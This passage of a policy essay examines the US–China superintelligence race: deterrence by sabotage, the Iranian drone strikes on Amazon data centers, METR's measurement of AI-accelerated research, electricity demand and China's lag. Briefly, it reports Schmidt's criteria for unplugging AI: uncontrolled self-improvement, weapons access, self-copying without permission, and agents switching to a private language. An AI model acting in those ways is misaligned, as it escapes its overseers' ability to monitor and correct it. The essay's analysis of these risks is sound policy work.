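The two sides also recommend opposite precautions. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each disperses, conceals and hardens its own so that an attack would accomplish little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise favor resilience over restricting the pace of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against such hardening. Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the threshold much earlier, to the production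 of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but some of AI's benefits would arrive later.

### One estimate of the odds

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
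| China then sabotages American AI, delaying it by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent for the outcome the paper predicts. By the same figures, the chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does *not* back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, though Delaney does not spell this out. Such an outcome would not always mean war, since the United States might rebuild and carry on. But if China acts, the chance that the standoff fails to work as intended is 40 percent by these figures.

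The figures are one analyst's judgment, and small changes to them would noticeably change the total. At 80 percent for each claim, it would be 51 percent. The figures are mainly useful for showing which claims are most in doubt. Delaney thinks the strategic case for sabotage is strong, but that governments may find sabotage psychologically and institutionally difficult to begin.

### The idea enters American policy debate

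By the end of 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, was describing a debate on AGI in which proposals ranged from a new Manhattan Project to a policy of military preemption. In August 2026 it published *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), a report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. One of the report's nine recommendations is an exercise in which policymakers would work through a hypothetical Chinese push for AGI and test "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop it from succeeding. At an online event the following week, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify an intervention.

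The roles in Schmidt's scenario are reversed here, with the United States fearing that it will fall behind. Stokes is also less certain about the stakes, arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might not always work. He acknowledges that there may be no distinct or observable moment when AGI emerges, in which case officials would not know when to intervene. His other recommendations include tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, opening diplomatic channels on AI with China, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first.

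Some coverage presented the exercise as a call for war. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed that demand to Stokes. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, also presented strikes as the report's suggestion. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But Stokes also warned that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries, according to a passage that the forum user Hotznplotzn copied from the coverage. Stokes treats an attack as an option that officials should examine before a crisis, and recommends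 only the exercise.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

By then, Iran had already attacked data centers. On 1 March 2026 its drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby, according to Fortune (2026). Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader the day before, Tuoi Tre News reported in *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, a company that runs computing for others on a vast scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

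The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the systems that put out the fires caused water damage. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that services were still disrupted ten days later.

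The attack supports the paper's claim that data centers are physically vulnerable, and it took only drones, not the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and colleagues had emphasized. It also supports the critics' point about dispersal, because the drones disabled only two of the three separate zones of Amazon's Emirati service.

Iran's strikes are much weaker evidence about whether China or the United States would bomb the other. Iran was already at war, its targets were in neighboring countries rather than on the territory of a nuclear power, and it wasn't trying to slow a race to superintelligence. Iran said it chose the Bahrain site because Amazon handled work for the American military there. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises a similar concern, that adversaries may increasingly target data centers to harm their rivals. An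 attacker with that motive doesn't need to know how close anyone is to superintelligence, so it may be more likely to act than Schmidt's Mr. Evil.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The deepest disagreement is over whether a short lead in automated research would grow into a large one. Outsiders can track this by comparing the leading systems with their nearest rivals as AI takes over more of the research. Schmidt's fear of a desperate attack becomes more plausible if the gap in ability keeps widening, and less so if rivals continue to match each advance within months.

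Governments could test how well they can monitor a rival's AI development before they have to rely on it. They could give analysts the kind of information a foreign intelligence service might collect on real data centers, then ask which were training frontier models and which were serving ordinary customers. Frequent mistakes would support Arnold's warning, while a high success rate would help MAIM's defenders, although it would not show that the analysts could spot a new algorithm.

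The value of sabotage depends on how quickly a developer can recover and how well it can train frontier models across distant sites. Companies learn something about both from accidental outages. The value also depends on how the time lost compares with the leader's margin, since a three-month delay may decide a close race but achieve nothing if the leader is far ahead.

The hardest question to answer in advance is how a nuclear power would respond to such an attack. Stokes's exercise could show how American officials expect to behave, but how Beijing would interpret their actions matters just as much. Track II talks like those Schmidt described would be one place to run the exercise with Chinese participants.

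## Self-improvement, electricity and the American lead

In Schmidt's scenario, the leader wins by letting AI improve itself. Earlier in the interview, he named uncontrolled self-improvement as a reason to switch a system off.

### When to unplug a system

Schmidt said the AI industry has a set of criteria for when to "metaphorically, unplug" a system. He named three of them, according to Coconote:

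- The system improves itself in a way that people cannot control.
- It gains direct access to weapons.
- It copies itself elsewhere without permission.

In December 2024, Schmidt had set a lower threshold for unplugging AI. *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve* (Confino, 2024) quotes him as saying that at that point "we need to seriously think about unplugging it". At TED, he called self-improvement a reason to unplug AI only if people could not control it. The start of uncontrolled self-improvement is hard to date because AI takes over research gradually. A developer can more easily log an AI's attempt to reach a weapon or copy a file.

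Schmidt gave these criteria in reply to Bengio, who had argued for halting autonomous agents in a TED talk that week. Schmidt called Bengio's concerns "very legitimate". He said he would unplug an agent that switched to its own language, because nobody could tell whether it was doing something "really bad or really amazing". But he rejected a general halt because of global competition.

A country that unplugs its best system gives its rivals time to catch up, just as a country that stopped developing agents would. Schmidt's first criterion for unplugging a system is also close to what wins the race in his scenario. A government that believes the winner will control the world has a strong reason to keep running a system it has doubts about.

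The leader has a selfish reason to unplug a system it cannot control, since the system may harm the leader before it harms the rival. With a six-month lead, the leader could also pause for a few months and still be ahead. But it would have to trust its estimate of the rival's progress, and a government that fears losing will tend to assume the rival is closer than it looks.

Schmidt has not resolved this tension. In March 2026 he said that AI was not "stoppable or controllable by any government or any single individual corporation", according to The Singju Post (2026). He wanted to make sure that "we don't cross lines", but said he was not suggesting slowing anything down. He thought American and Chinese leaders might agree on limits only after AI had caused a disaster, "hopefully a small one". He stressed that this was a prediction and that he did not want it to happen. Such an agreement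 would remove the disadvantage of being the only country to unplug its AI, but he expected it to come too late to prevent the first disaster.

### Whether AI is improving itself

Schmidt has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is already improving itself. At an event held by his think tank, he said that "the computers are now doing self-improvement", according to City AM's *Former Google CEO warns AI may soon ignore human control*. In December 2025 he told a Harvard forum that this was "not true today" and predicted it would happen within four years, Brown and Rudavsky (2025) reported. In March 2026 he again said it was "not happening yet".

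Part of the conflict comes from different definitions of self-improvement. City AM describes a process in which AI forms hypotheses, tests them in robotic laboratories and learns from the results. By March 2026 Schmidt had a stricter test, in which someone tells a system to start, learn everything, discover things and report what it learned. He had just spent a week reviewing research on the subject. He said laboratory tests showed self-improvement only in limited cases that were "kind of demos", and that scientists did not agree on how to achieve true self-improvement.

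According to a blog post from late November 2026, Schmidt has changed his mind. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026) reproduces an X user's post that quotes him as saying "It's occurring now, this month" and that he cannot keep up. The blog gives no date or place for the remark. Without the original recording or a report from an established outlet, the quotation is poor evidence of what he now believes.

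The evidence about AI research itself is better. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

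METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. If these effects are additive, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers.

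A doubling is large, but much smaller than the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. By the earlier arithmetic, it would turn a six-month lead into a lead of one year instead of five. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if each gain sped up the next, a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But one measured doubling cannot show that the gains will compound, which Schmidt's argument depends on.

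Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica cautions that it may not apply to more complex work. This matters for self-improvement because, in the process Schmidt describes, a company keeps only the changes that make the next system better, so something has to judge them. AI can run this process with little help when a program can check the answer. Without such a check, a model that misjudges its own work could keep bad changes. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and warned that other work might not have sped up as much.

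People still play a large part in AI development. In August 2026 they were choosing research goals, validating results and overseeing the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help, and writes in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet". It also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR estimates only a doubling of progress. The two figures use different baselines, but they suggest that writing code was not the main constraint on research.

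Governments would find all this even harder to judge from outside. METR had Anthropic's cooperation and still could not narrow its estimate below a range of 1.1 to 2.9. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. A rival's intelligence service would have to decide whether recursive self-improvement had begun with far less information than METR had.

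### The limit on invention

Schmidt said "non-stationarity of objectives" kept AI from applying a pattern from one field to another. Reinforcement learning works best when the goal stays fixed, as in Go, but in scientific discovery, he said, "the rules keep changing".

His account of DeepMind illustrates the kind of step he meant. After AlphaGo's victory, people rather than the AI recognized that the experience would carry over to protein folding, a biology problem that also had a defined endpoint. The company then put the same team to work on it.

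By August 2026, frontier models were beginning to produce original discoveries, according to Axios. This alone does not refute Schmidt's claim, because a discovery can be original without borrowing from a distant field. A record of whether a person or the AI supplied the decisive idea, and where that idea came from, would be better evidence.

Schmidt expected AI to advance first in fields where answers are easy to check. He told Congress in April 2025 that within a year the industry would build AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students. In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he named mathematics and programming as the fields most suited to systems that train on their own output, because a machine can check a proof without running a physical experiment, which is not the case in biology. Epoch AI found faster progress in programming and mathematics, which fits this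 account, but gains within those fields do not show that AI can connect distant fields.

### Ninety gigawatts

Schmidt said on stage that he had testified that week about the country's need for another 90 gigawatts. The official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), roughly supports him. He told the committee that data centers would need 29 more gigawatts by 2027 and another 67 by 2030, for a total of 96. He considered this among the most likely estimates but did not name its source in his opening statement, and the estimate does not appear in his written testimony.

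According to the same record, he said many people expect data centers' share of American power generation to rise from 3 to 99 percent, which must be a slip or a transcription error. Another witness, former deputy energy secretary David Turk, cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection of 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023.

Schmidt had given Congress the 92 GW figure as an estimate of additional demand, but by March 2026 he was describing "an estimated 92 GW shortage of power" by 2030. The shortage would equal the additional demand only if nobody built any new power supply for data centers in the meantime.

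His comparison with nuclear power also changed. On stage he equated 90 gigawatts with 90 nuclear plants, at one gigawatt each. In 2026 he assumed 1.5 gigawatts per plant, which gives about 60 plants. Both assumptions are reasonable, since a large reactor produces about a gigawatt and many plants have more than one reactor. The comparison conveys the scale of the demand but not how the country would meet it. Schmidt told Congress that the current model was mostly natural gas and renewables.

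Forecasts made since then vary widely. S&P Global's 451 Research put the grid power supplied to American data centers, including cryptocurrency mining, at 64.4 gigawatts in 2025 and expects it to reach 183.2 gigawatts in 2030. The Energy Department attributed 50 gigawatts of new peak demand by 2030 to data centers, according to Utility Dive. The table compares the increases these forecasts imply with Schmidt's.

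| Forecast | Added data center demand by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Schmidt's testimony, April 2025 | 96 GW |
| 451 Research, June 2025 | about 59 GW |
| Energy Department, July 2025 | 50 GW |
| 451 Research, April 2026 | about 119 GW |

Schmidt's figure was high when he gave it, but 451 Research has since doubled its forecast, which now exceeds his. Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025) reports that BloombergNEF expects total demand of only 106 gigawatts by 2035, and calls that forecast conservative compared with several others. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of American electricity by 2030, a range 60 percent higher than in its earlier scenarios. Ninety gigawatts is thus a plausible estimate, though not an established requirement.

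Schmidt now has a financial stake in the answer. His March 2026 commentary in Fortune, *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions*, argues that technology companies should build data centers next to their own power sources. That is the business of Bolt, which he co-founded and chairs, according to the byline. He made the original claim to Congress before he co-founded Bolt, so his stake cannot explain that claim, but it is a reason to check his later figures against other forecasts.

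Schmidt also owns about 1 percent of Anthropic, a stake that could be worth $20 billion if the company goes public at its target value, according to *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt worked 60-hour weeks* (Fore, 2026). Excitement about self-improving AI would presumably help that investment, yet he played down the state of the technology in March.

It is less clear that electricity is the most important limit. Schmidt called it AI's "natural limit" in July 2025, according to *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech’s holy grail* (Smith, 2025). A year later he considered money the main limit on data centers, according to ZN.ua's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*. He estimates that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $50 billion, so 92 gigawatts would cost about $4.6 trillion. He does not expect more efficient systems to reduce the total cost, because people use more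 of a thing when it gets cheaper, an effect known as the Jevons paradox.

Construction is behind schedule. In his Fortune commentary, Schmidt cited an analysis of nearly 800 large projects that found only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were under construction. These delays matter to his scenario because a company can run only as many AI researchers as it can power. A shortage would slow the leader's progress and help a rival that builds power plants faster. Schmidt told Congress that China was investing heavily in its grid.

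Building abroad would avoid some of the electricity shortage. In the interview, Schmidt suggested using the Arab world, which he said was building five to ten gigawatts of data centers. Eleven months later, Iran's attacks on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf showed the risk of building there.

### How far behind China is

Schmidt assumed the six-month gap for his TED scenario and did not present it as a measurement of China's position. Two days before the interview, he had told Congress that China was "very close behind us" and that DeepSeek was on a par with some of the top models. In July 2026 he put China's lag at half a year, according to ZN.ua. That October he said that the gap had been one or two years a year or two earlier and had since shrunk to about six months, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026).

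If the October account is right, the American lead at the time of the TED interview was probably longer than the one Schmidt imagined on stage. A longer lead is hard to reconcile with what he told Congress that week. China Daily gives no method for his estimate, so it is best treated as a well-connected observer's impression.

The American lead could be measured independently by counting the months between an American model first reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it. The result would depend on the test, since a Chinese model could match an American one on benchmarks and still be less useful in a laboratory. Comparisons of public models also omit unreleased systems, such as the Anthropic models whose results METR reviewed.

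Measuring the lead in months can also hide a change in how much progress separates the two countries. If METR's estimate for Anthropic holds for American developers in general, they now make as much progress in six months as they used to make in a year. Schmidt says the American lead fell from one or two years to six months, but those six months would then equal about a year of progress at the old pace. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, they would equal a little over eight months.

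By either count, the gap has not widened as the slope argument predicts, even though AI was already speeding up research at a leading American company. Chinese developers may have sped up too, or learned enough from American work to keep pace. A doubling may also be too small or too recent to have widened the gap.
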